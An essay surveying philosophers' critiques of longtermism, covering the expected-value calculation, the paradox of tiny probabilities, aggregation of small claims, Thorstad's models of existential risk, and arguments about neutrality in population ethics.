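# Philosophers' critiques of longtermism: its expected-value arithmetic and its claim to impartiality

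## The longtermist calculation and the philosophers who reviewed it

Longtermism is the view that a key moral priority of our time is to improve the long-term future, meaning thousands or even millions of years. Kieran Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), credits the word to two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and dates it to about 2017. MacAskill presented the view to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The best-known argument for longtermism is a calculation that so many people could live after us that even a slight cut in the chance of human extinction is worth an enormous amount. Several academic philosophers, including Setiya and Amia Srinivasan, object that this calculation depends on answers to contested moral questions, though it looks like plain arithmetic.

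Longtermism came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Philosophers in Oxford and others began it around 2009 to 2011. In 2009 MacAskill and Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Two years later MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015) explains the method through MacAskill's examples. He measures good in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year of life in full health. Antiretroviral drugs give a 40-year-old Aids patient 6.5 of these, and curing a blind 20-year-old gives 30, so the cure does more good. MacAskill also asks what would have happened anyway. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but somebody else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them.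 A financier who gives $50,000 a year for mosquito nets can expect to save about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

Some effective altruists applied the same reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept. It is less obvious than it sounds why extinction should be so much worse than other disasters. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them. One common answer, which the longtermist calculation relies on, is that survival allows more flourishing lives.

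### Three premises and a sum

In his book, MacAskill argues from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better.

To support the first premise, MacAskill imagines a hiker who leaves broken glass on a trail. If a child will cut herself on it, it hardly matters whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. On this view, distance in time is like distance in space. The reviewer for City Journal traces the idea to Peter Singer, who argued that a starving child abroad has as strong a claim on us as a child drowning in front of us. MacAskill allows extra weight for family, friends and people who have benefited us, and claims only that future people matter significantly.

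The second premise concerns the number of future people. If humanity lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and the population stays at its current size, eighty trillion people are yet to come, or ten thousand for everyone now alive. The book prints some of the future population as stick figures, each representing ten billion people. Reich and Manuali report in *The Long, Long, Long Run* that the full set would fill 20,000 pages.

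The third premise depends on history as well as ethics. MacAskill rates a change by multiplying its significance (how much good it does on average), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have happened anyway). His longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have come without the early abolitionists. Plant (2023), in the journal review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds this hard to believe, since in other rights movements many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists did bring the end of slavery forward by 300 years, that magnificent achievement would be a poor precedent for influencing the next million years.

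Plant also notices that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better; nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. What's missing is a comparison between the good we can do for the far future and the good we can do elsewhere. Longtermists usually make it with expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. For a project that lowers the risk of extinction, the simplest version is

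**expected value = (reduction in extinction probability) × (number of future lives) × (value of each life)**

Suppose a project cuts the probability of extinction by one in a billion, and eighty trillion future lives are at stake. The expected gain is 80,000 lives. In 2015 MacAskill estimated that a gift of $3,400 for mosquito nets saves one life, so if a life added to the far future counts as much as a life saved now, the project does as much good as $272 million spent on nets. If lives that would otherwise never begin count for nothing, only the eight billion people already alive are at stake, and the expected gain drops to eight lives, or $27,200 of nets. The two results differ by a factor of ten thousand because they value future lives differently, not because they assume different facts about the risk.

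Two versions of longtermism differ in how much weight they give the result of this calculation. Weak longtermism, the version defined at the start of this section, holds that the far future is *a* key priority. Strong longtermism holds that far-future effects are the most important consideration in our most important decisions. The book defends only the weak version, but MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had argued for the strong one in a 2019 paper. Reich and Manuali quote a passage from that paper in which short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". MacAskill and Greaves dropped the passage from a later draft, and MacAskill told a reporter they feared it was misleading.

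### What the sum takes for granted

Using the formula requires several choices. The probability of human extinction can't be estimated from past frequencies, because humans have never gone extinct. Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, notes that MacAskill works with credences, or degrees of belief, and for artificial intelligence relies on those of surveyed experts. Anyone using the formula must also decide whether to give a one-in-a-billion chance its full weight. Multiplying by the number of lives assumes that benefits to separate people add up to a single total, which a moral theory that compares people's claims one against one need not accept. The next section examines both the use of tiny probabilities and the summing of benefits.

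Estimates of the number of future people also vary, partly because they differ in who gets counted. Setiya assumes a million years at a tenth of today's population and gets eight trillion. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, cites an estimate of 625 quadrillion from the website Our World in Data and Bostrom's argument for well over 10<sup>46</sup>, which includes digital people. The essay then discusses whether a good life that would otherwise never have existed is worth as much as a premature death prevented, and the value term depends on the answer. According to the essay, effective altruists commonly say it is, but its author feels conflicted. This question belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with bringing people into existence, which the section after next covers.

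The last choice is easy to miss because no term in the formula represents it. The sum is the same no matter who calculates it, and no matter whether the people who benefit are that person's own children or strangers a million years away. Counting value this way means adopting a particular standpoint, and the third section below is about whether that standpoint is as neutral as it looks.

### Where "moral mathematics" comes from

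Moral mathematics means the rules by which we count, weigh and add benefits and harms across people, times and probabilities. The phrase goes back to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who called a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" (Parfit, 1984). He had in mind mistakes that people make about large groups. One is to credit each member with an equal share of whatever the group achieves, rather than with the difference that member made. Another is to ignore effects on other people because they are too small to notice.

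Parfit (1981) had also rejected some writers' proposal that a utilitarian, someone who aims at the greatest total benefit, should ignore very small chances. His example, in *Correspondence*, was an American presidential election. One vote has only a minute chance of deciding the result, but a utilitarian who ignored chances that small would have no reason to vote, or to contribute to many other public goods.

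Philosophers have disputed these corrections. Shrader-Frechette (1987), writing about people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak had harmed slightly and imperceptibly, agreed that such harms matter but called Parfit's three main arguments for counting them highly questionable. A year later, in *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew one of his five corrections. He had accused others of ignoring the effects of what we do together, but now believed "that the mistake was mine."

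Like Parfit's case for voting, the longtermist calculation multiplies a minute probability by a very large population. But most of the people who gain from a better president exist whoever wins, while most of the people in the longtermist's total will exist only if we survive. Someone could therefore accept everything Parfit wrote about elections and still object to the longtermist calculation. Setiya objects to it in a piece whose title recalls Parfit's.

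### Two essays, seven years apart

Srinivasan's essay, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *Doing Good Better*, appeared in the *London Review of Books* in 2015, about two years before the term "longtermism" was in use. The book is mostly about charities, careers and shopping. Her target is effective altruism, and she gives existential risk only a couple of paragraphs. She introduces it through a conference at Google's headquarters that summer, much of which was about existential risk, according to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Srinivasan works through Bostrom's numbers, which the next section examines, and observes that a movement that began with malaria nets ends up recommending more money for research on AI, to a Silicon Valley audience that would like to think its work matters to all humanity. This is a plausible explanation of why the argument caught on, but it gives no reason to think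 the multiplication is wrong, since a conclusion can flatter its audience and still be true.

Srinivasan's philosophical objections are more general. The first is that the less certain the figures are, the less a calculation adds to common sense about what is worth doing. The second is that a person who calculates in this way tries to step outside their own point of view, which is where she thinks all ethical action has to start. Both objections apply to longtermism, though she wasn't writing about it. The essay is also partly sympathetic. Halfway through reading the book, she set up a regular donation to one of the charities it recommends, and she grants that effective altruists could in principle include justice or self-determination in their calculations.

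Setiya's essay in the *Boston Review* of 15 August 2022 is about *What We Owe the Future*. He calls utilitarianism radically counterintuitive but grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, because theirs is a "bounded altruism" that respects other people's rights. He also grants that even someone who puts their own family first has reason to do some good for strangers, most of whom may not have been born yet. The usual objections to utilitarianism therefore don't refute longtermism, so Setiya looks for a problem within altruism. He finds it in population ethics, where MacAskill has to reject the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself.

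Setiya also disputes some of MacAskill's factual claims. MacAskill writes that even 15 degrees of warming would not take most regions past the lethal limit for crops. In a passage of his essay reproduced in the blog post *Population ethics*, Setiya replies that the world was last six degrees hotter than in preindustrial times 251 million years ago, during an extinction that wiped out more than 90 per cent of species. He doubts that we could survive six degrees of warming, let alone fifteen.

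Other philosophers soon took issue with Setiya. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Richard Chappell complains that Setiya lists the drawbacks of MacAskill's view of population but none of neutrality's. Chappell argues that any complete moral theory has to say something about helping others and about uncertainty, so these puzzles are not only for utilitarians. *Neutrality and Longtermism*, a handout Katie Steele prepared for a talk, quotes Setiya's conclusion that small risks of extinction do not swamp our ethical equations. Steele denies that longtermism depends on any one idiosyncratic moral premise, and says that neutrality has longtermist implications of its own.

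### The other reviewers

Regina Rini, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, questions whether anyone can list the outcomes to which the probabilities are supposed to attach. In a comparison Wolfendale quotes, she says we can no more anticipate the needs of star-faring people millions of years from now than Pleistocene chieftains could have helped us by putting aside flint for our spearheads. Wolfendale objects mainly to the value term. MacAskill needs a single quantity, well-being, to which art, knowledge and liberty are only means. Wolfendale doubts that there is such a quantity to maximise, any more than there is a best possible painting.

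Two reviewers object to longtermism's impartial standpoint. Kathleen Stock, in UnHerd, dislikes an ethics in which there is no real excuse for putting your own life and loved ones ahead of complete strangers, and she calls MacAskill's way of assessing threats bloodless. Baggini makes the objection more carefully in *Save the Children’s Children*. He agrees that all lives have equal value, but says it doesn't follow that each of us must treat them equally. He thinks a parent who gave their own child no more love than other children would be a moral monster.

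Reich and Manuali challenge the calculation's conclusion rather than its inputs. They argue that MacAskill holds either strong longtermism, which would override the interests of people now living, or a weak version that adds little to common sense. They suspect that he chose which version to present in the book for public relations reasons, and they have some evidence. In a 2019 forum post, MacAskill argued for reserving the unqualified term "longtermism" for the weaker idea, partly because policymakers and business leaders would find it attractive. This may be a fair criticism of the book, but judging whether the strong view is true still requires working through the calculation.

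City Journal's reviewer defends the use of calculation, arguing that governments in the pandemic had to weigh children's lost learning against deaths among the vulnerable and could not do that by intuition. The reviewer says mathematics can't determine what we should value, only what we should do once we know. Srinivasan and Setiya could accept that. They object to value judgments already built into the calculation, such as the one that accounts for the difference between $272 million and $27,200.

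Since these reviews, the argument has moved into academic journals and books. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a peer-reviewed, open-access volume from Oxford University Press, contains chapters by both supporters and critics. They include Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, a chapter by Steele on neutrality, and others on how well anyone can forecast the distant future. In a critical chapter, Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He still thinks we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now, but that we often ought to act for the sake of people alive today even when a longtermist project would do more expected good.

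## Tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous futures

The most extreme longtermist sum in Srinivasan's essay comes from Nick Bostrom. He estimates that 10<sup>52</sup> people could live in the future if humans master interstellar travel and learn to upload minds to computers. Give that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and suppose we can lower existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is

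**10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives**

or 10<sup>21</sup> times a billion lives. Srinivasan gives a smaller figure, a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people now living, which is 10<sup>20</sup> lives. She copied it correctly. A forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, quotes the sentence from Bostrom's paper with the same hundred billion in it, and the readers who redid the multiplication found his answer too low by a factor of ten billion. The argument doesn't turn on the slip, because 10<sup>20</sup> lives already outweigh everyone alive many times over. Still, there are few calculations in which an error of that size would leave the conclusion where it was.

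Setiya gives an example with more modest numbers, in which we can either save a million people today or cut the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001 per cent, which gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 8 trillion lives. The second option saves at least 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian would let the million die, and would even kill them if that reduced the risk by as much and had no other bad effects. Effective altruists who respect rights would refuse to kill, but when they choose between the two ways of helping, reducing the risk still has the higher expected value.

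The two examples differ in kind as well as in size. Few people would want an engineer to ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a dam above a city will fail. Bostrom's probabilities multiply to 10<sup>−22</sup>, and nobody has experience acting on a chance that small. An objection to tiny probabilities may therefore succeed against Bostrom's example but fail against Setiya's.

### Uncertain inputs and convenient answers

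Srinivasan complains that uncertain figures add little to common sense. MacAskill had some data to work with when he helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had historically become MPs, and from this and some estimates of the money an MP influences, he put the expected value of her running at £8 million. Srinivasan asks what the figure would be for someone who wanted to become an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Estimating it would require a probability and a value for an unrecognisably different world, and a future of uploaded minds is at least as unrecognisable.

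The complaint is right about Bostrom's sum, which includes 10<sup>52</sup> lives, so the likely error is plainly at least as large as the difference between the options. But it is too sweeping as a general rule. A rough estimate can still be useful when the options differ by more than the likely error, and common sense is little help in deciding, for instance, how much to spend on looking for asteroids.

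She is more worried that people can get whatever answer they want from a model this flexible. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the number of future lives run from 10<sup>14</sup>, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10<sup>36</sup>, if it fills the Milky Way. Anyone free to choose between those figures can make almost any risk reduction look more valuable than almost any charity. But people who rely on intuition can also reach the conclusions they want, and they give critics no numbers to check.

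### The devil's tickets

Another reply longtermists give to the charge of absurdity is that everyone has this problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, introduce it with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability below 10<sup>−21</sup>, and you die that night. The series of swaps seems mad, even though each one looked like a good deal.

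Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness:** however good a sure payoff is, and however tiny a probability, some larger finite payoff at that tiny probability is better.
- **Timidity:** sometimes a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any finite increase in its size.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

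The proof starts with a payoff you are certain to get. If the theory isn't timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a slightly lower probability. Repeating this trade produces a chain of prospects, each better than the one before, with probabilities as low as you like. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless (philosophers also say "fanatical"). The total view is reckless when combined with expected value, because it sets no upper limit on the value of adding good lives.

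Richard Chappell, who complained that Setiya listed the costs of only one view of population, makes a similar argument from this result. If every theory has an ugly implication here, a critic can't refute expected value by pointing to the one it has. The critic has to say which of the other two properties to accept and why it is less bad.

Timidity, the obvious candidate, has an implausible consequence. On one timid theory, a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. Now imagine a machine that has a 10 per cent chance, decided by a raffle, of saving 1,000 people. A redesigned version would, if the raffle is won, save 10,000 people, with a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. That is clearly an improvement. A second redesign, with the same failure rate, would save 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After a thousand such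 improvements, the machine would save 10<sup>1,003</sup> people or, when it fails, nobody. This gives a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number, but on the timid theory it is no better than the original.

The usual ways of being timid have their own problems. If the value of good outcomes has a ceiling, the importance of ending extreme poverty could depend on how many wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, since those might have brought the universe close to the ceiling. If one instead ignores every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, the trouble is that every outcome falls below it when described finely enough. And a threshold as low as one in 10<sup>30</sup> wouldn't even exclude Bostrom's example.

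Recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. Someone who is unsure which theory is true, and weighs the theories by expected utility, must also act recklessly if they give recklessness any credence at all.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (Schwitzgebel 2024) proposes avoiding the whole choice by not applying formal decision theory to such cases. Schwitzgebel treats the theory as a model that works in a limited range, and he thinks we can rationally disregard it below some vaguely bounded level of probability. Chappell objected in the comments that this is a cop-out, because any dispositions you have about the devil's offers are reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not you write them down as a formula. Schwitzgebel answered that he needn't commit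 in advance to what he would do if the devil turned up. That seems reasonable for a dying man with a ticket, but it is less helpful to a foundation that has to decide this year whether to fund work on a remote risk, because declining to commit means not funding it.

So Chappell is right that the critics need to offer an alternative. But the paradox is not a positive reason to accept Bostrom's calculation, and Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods.

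### Adding up small claims

Even if the expected-value ranking is correct and the far-future project does produce more good, it may not follow that we should choose it. Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) illustrates this with a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make the passengers late. With enough passengers, the total inconvenience may be worse than one death, but it seems wrong to let the man die no matter how many passengers there are.

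Many philosophers explain this by refusing to add the passengers' complaints together. No passenger experiences the sum of the delays, so none has a complaint as large as the man's. On the strictest version, we compare complaints one person at a time and act on the strongest. A milder version allows adding smaller harms together when each is serious enough to be relevant. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then outweigh saving one from death, but preventing late arrivals cannot, however many there are.

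Curran applies this to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A hundred million people face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. It would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But each of the hundred million gains only a five-in-ten-million reduction in the chance of death, while each patient gains near-certain survival. If many small claims can't add up to outweigh a large one, Arthur should treat the patients. Curran assumes that future people have the same sort of claims on us as people now alive, so her argument doesn't depend on discounting them.

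One reply is that public health programmes also give each person a tiny benefit, and we justify them by the people who would otherwise have died, whoever they turn out to be. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Curran answers that this justification works only when the risks are independent. If 100 million people each run a separate 0.005 per cent risk of a fatal disease, about 5,000 of them will die, so giving everyone a preventive pill addresses 5,000 strong complaints. An asteroid or a rogue AI, however, kills everyone or no one. Since there is no outcome in which 5,000 people die, each person's complaint about death must still be heavily discounted for its improbability.

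Curran sees that this argument has an uncomfortable implication. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting above a city of ten million, and one man, Donald, is in a hospital elsewhere. Her reasoning seems to require the government to treat Donald and leave the city at risk. She calls this a hard bullet to bite, and tries to avoid it by judging whole programmes instead of single projects. Volcanoes and floods keep happening, so a government that prepares for all of them can reasonably expect to save somebody eventually. She thinks we can't expect the same from work on catastrophic risks. Her conclusion therefore depends on how likely the catastrophes are, which she had seemed able to set aside.

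### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the adding and the multiplying and asks what they produce when done with care. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a model due to Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

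**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r**

The future is worth four centuries like ours if existential risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later centuries as they were. Our chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

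**fr × v/r = fv**

The level of risk cancels out in this model, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but proportionally less future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1. Even abolishing it is worth only one century. The one-in-a-billion project in the opening section gained 80,000 expected lives on the assumption that survival would lead to eighty trillion future people. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, surviving this one leads to an expected five centuries of people, about forty billion, and the project gains 40 expected lives.

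Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, traces the larger published figures to three errors. One is confusing the risk in a single period with the cumulative risk over all periods. In a cautious scenario, Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, giving 10<sup>16</sup> lives. He calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million of those lives. This is true only if the reduction applies to the chance of extinction at any time in the billion years. But even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the present figure at 15 to 20 per cent, so the risk would have to fall about a hundred-thousand-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries.

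Another error is to ignore background risk, the risk of extinction from other causes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad reran their models with a total extinction risk of 20 per cent in every century, then again with the added assumption that the spending reduces biological risk only in our own century. The table gives the lowest cost per life-year in each model.

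| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | With background risk | With background risk, effect limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.00014 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.00008 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Good global health charities save a life-year for about $100. The biosecurity spending costs less per life-year than that in every row of the original column, but not in any row of the last column.

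The remaining error concerns population. Longtermists often multiply the number of people a region could support by the time it stays habitable, but people don't reproduce until they fill the space available. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most developed countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever live. On that projection, MacAskill would need two or three stick figures to represent future people instead of five million. Thorstad admits that such projections could be wrong, but he doubts that high-fertility groups will reverse the decline, since fertility is falling quickly in those groups too.

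Longtermists have a strong answer to most of this, because it depends on a constant risk that they need not believe in. Ord and others think we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. *High risk, low reward* includes this possibility. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, but it is worth only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries.

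Thorstad argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting a short period of danger followed by a large enough drop in risk. Greater international unity, for example, might make governments care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already hold at least a twentieth of the world's population, so this could make the problem at most twenty times as important to them, and risk would have to fall by a far larger factor. He sets aside Bostrom's idea that advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to control the risks.

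Thorstad's arguments show only that a safe era is unsupported, but he would have to show that it is very improbable. Someone who gives a 10 per cent credence to a short period of danger followed by a safe era, and otherwise accepts the constant-risk model, should value the cut at about 16 centuries, 160 times what the constant-risk model alone gives. If the later risk is one in a million per century, a credence of 1 per cent gives a value of 160 centuries. The longtermist is again multiplying a smallish probability by a huge value, but 1 per cent is far larger than 10<sup>−22</sup>, and most people who reject fanaticism would take it seriously.

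Despite his title, Thorstad also doesn't challenge the moral part of the mathematics. He says he works within a broadly totalist and consequentialist framework so that he can argue from longtermists' own assumptions. He corrects only their probabilities and population forecasts. Someone could accept all his corrections, still hold that every future life adds value, and return to longtermism if the risks after this century came to look lower. Setiya and Curran would still object to longtermism in that case.

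### When the probability is not tiny

In 2015 Srinivasan could present worry about AI as the product of an extremely remote chance and an enormous future. Some estimates of existential risk were already high. Thorstad cites a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants gave a median 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. High estimates have since spread well beyond such conferences. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, was at least 5 per cent. Earlier that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

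These are opinions, so Srinivasan's point about uncertain inputs still applies. But if the risk is anywhere near 5 per cent, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on 10<sup>52</sup> future people. Lowering the chance of extinction from 5 per cent to 4.5 would save, in expectation, 40 million people alive today, without counting anyone in the far future. Thorstad's result doesn't undermine this case either, because when *f* is a tenth, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century's value, which is a great deal.

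Even when a risk is large, one person may not be able to do much about it. If an effort cut the risk by half a percentage point, a donor who supplied a ten-thousandth of that effort, and had a proportionate effect, would change the probability by five in ten million, the same as Arthur. That donor is in the position of Parfit's voter, and the probability is far larger than that of winning with the devil's last ticket. Curran's objection still partly holds, because a half-point cut in each person's risk of death gives them a much weaker claim than a dying patient's. But that cut is ten times what the people under the volcano stood to gain, and Curran agrees that their government ought to protect them.

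## Whether creating more happy people makes the world better

Thorstad's corrections reduce the number of future lives in the longtermist calculation, but they keep the assumption that each life adds value just by being lived. Setiya thinks this assumption is the real mistake. He writes that MacAskill's moral revolution rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the most important being that adding a happy person makes the world better.

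The simplest theory on which creating more happy people makes the world better is the total view, which ranks populations by their total well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 800 billion units. A trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a trillion units, so the total view ranks them higher, even if a life at level 1 is barely worth living. The view implies that for any flourishing population, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

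Setiya rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill doesn't, and Plant notes that MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement saying that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant worries that readers will take this for a grudging consensus, when many philosophers still reject the total view outright. MacAskill does think a life has to be slightly better than barely worth living before it adds value, but this makes little practical difference.

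### What remains if neutrality is true

Setiya prefers the intuition of neutrality, which Jan Narveson summed up by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The philosopher John Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, argues that this intuition is not just a worry about overcrowding. If the resources new people used up outweighed the value of their lives, the same would be true on average of people already here, and we would be glad to be rid of them. Instead we work hard to keep them alive. Neutrality applies to lives from the barely worthwhile to the very good, and some people set no upper limit. It does not apply to lives full of suffering, which nearly everyone thinks it is bad to create.

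If neutrality is true, the eighty trillion people who might live after us add nothing to the case for preventing extinction. The case then rests on the harm to the eight billion who would die, including the loss of any projects that made sense only if others came after them. That harm would still be worse than any disaster in history. But extinction would be comparable to other causes of mass death, and a donor could weigh efforts to prevent it against malaria nets in the ordinary way.

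Neutrality also leaves us a reason to improve the lives of people who will exist whatever we do, but almost no particular person in the far future fits that description. Plant imagines a policy that causes Bob to be born instead of Angela. It isn't better for Angela not to exist, and Bob wouldn't have existed without the policy, so it is hard to say whom the policy has helped. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. MacAskill uses it against neutrality, arguing that if only benefits to particular people count, a climate policy that changes who gets born can't make the future better.

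Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, answers that we can have obligations to whoever comes after us without having them to anyone in particular. A school can owe next year's pupils a safe building before it knows who will enrol. If this is right, someone who accepts neutrality can work to prevent a hot or tyrannical future without having to want that future to contain more people.

### No child, a child with migraines, a healthy child

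MacAskill's main argument against neutrality concerns a couple who are thinking of having a child. The woman has a vitamin deficiency, and a child conceived now would suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements and they wait, they will have a healthy child. They can also have no child. Suppose neutrality means that having either child is exactly as good as having none. Then

**healthy child = no child = child with migraines**

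and it follows that the healthy child and the child with migraines are equally good outcomes. But it is clearly better to wait, so neutrality must be false.

Setiya replies that neutrality puts childlessness on a par with having a child whose life goes well enough, but doesn't make the outcomes equal. Two options are on a par when they can be compared and neither is better, yet they aren't exactly equal. In an analogy he admits is frivolous, being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay. Suppose a philosopher's job at £40,000 is on a par with life as a poet. Raising the pay to £41,000 makes the job better, but not necessarily better than being a poet. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra £1,000 would have made the philosopher's job the better option.

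The contradiction disappears for the same reason. Two things that each equal a third must equal each other, but two things can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. The healthy child can therefore be a better outcome than the child with migraines while both are on a par with no child. One reader complained online that Setiya had ignored transitivity. Chappell, who rejects neutrality himself, pointed out in Setiya's defence that parity, as the philosopher Ruth Chang developed it, is not supposed to be transitive. Broome agrees that neutrality can't mean equality, and he too considers a looser relation but rejects it on other grounds. MacAskill's argument therefore defeats only the version of neutrality that relies on equality, which its defenders can give up.

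Wolfendale thinks the puzzle arises only for someone who insists on ranking all three outcomes together. We can say instead that *if* the couple have a child, they should have it in the way that avoids the migraines. This obligation is conditional, so it implies nothing about how having either child compares with having none.

Setiya also has to explain why parents are right to be glad that their children exist. In a passage quoted in City Journal, he writes, "Once someone is born, you should welcome their existence as a good thing," but he says it doesn't follow that you should have seen their birth beforehand as an improvement to the world. The magazine's reviewer asks how adding something good, and nothing bad, could fail to be an improvement.

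Setiya can reasonably answer that gladness of this kind is directed at a particular person. Parents of an unplanned daughter can be delighted with her and still think they would have made no mistake by staying childless, because before she was conceived there was nobody for them to be delighted with. This explains why the two attitudes are compatible, but it doesn't show that the world was no better for her birth, and someone who already accepts the total view has no reason to be persuaded.

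### How a neutral birth can cancel a loss

Broome's objection is more serious, because it applies to the version of neutrality that the migraine argument doesn't refute. I illustrate it with a small example that Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, takes from Wlodek Rabinowicz. The numbers are levels of well-being, and I have named the people and the outcomes.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
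|---|---|---|---|
| Small world | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| Unequal world | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal world | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only difference between Small and Unequal is that Cara exists, so by neutrality Unequal is not worse than Small. Equal is better than Unequal, since the same three people have more well-being in total (9 instead of 8) and share it evenly. So Equal can't be worse than Small. If it were, Small would also be better than Unequal, which neutrality rules out. But in the move from Small to Equal, Ben loses a quarter of his well-being, and the only other change is Cara's birth, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change plus a neutral change should be bad overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out losses.

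Neutrality about adding people can also keep a gain to an existing person from making the world better. Suppose only Ann and Ben exist, and Ben's wellbeing is 3. On this view, raising it to 4 while adding Cara at 1 doesn't make the world better, even though Ben gains and Cara's life is worth living.

Broome is mainly concerned with climate change. He cites an estimate by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that in a pessimistic scenario it will kill about 7 million people a year by 2100, against about 1.5 million if the world makes moderately strenuous efforts to slow it. Climate change will also raise or lower the number of people born, and Broome expects this difference to grow over the generations. Neutrality was supposed to let us ignore the difference. But if neutrality is greedy, a large enough change in population can cancel out the badness of all those deaths, and we would have to say that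 climate change is probably neutral. Broome thinks this is absurd and gives up neutrality about value, though he finds the intuition very attractive.

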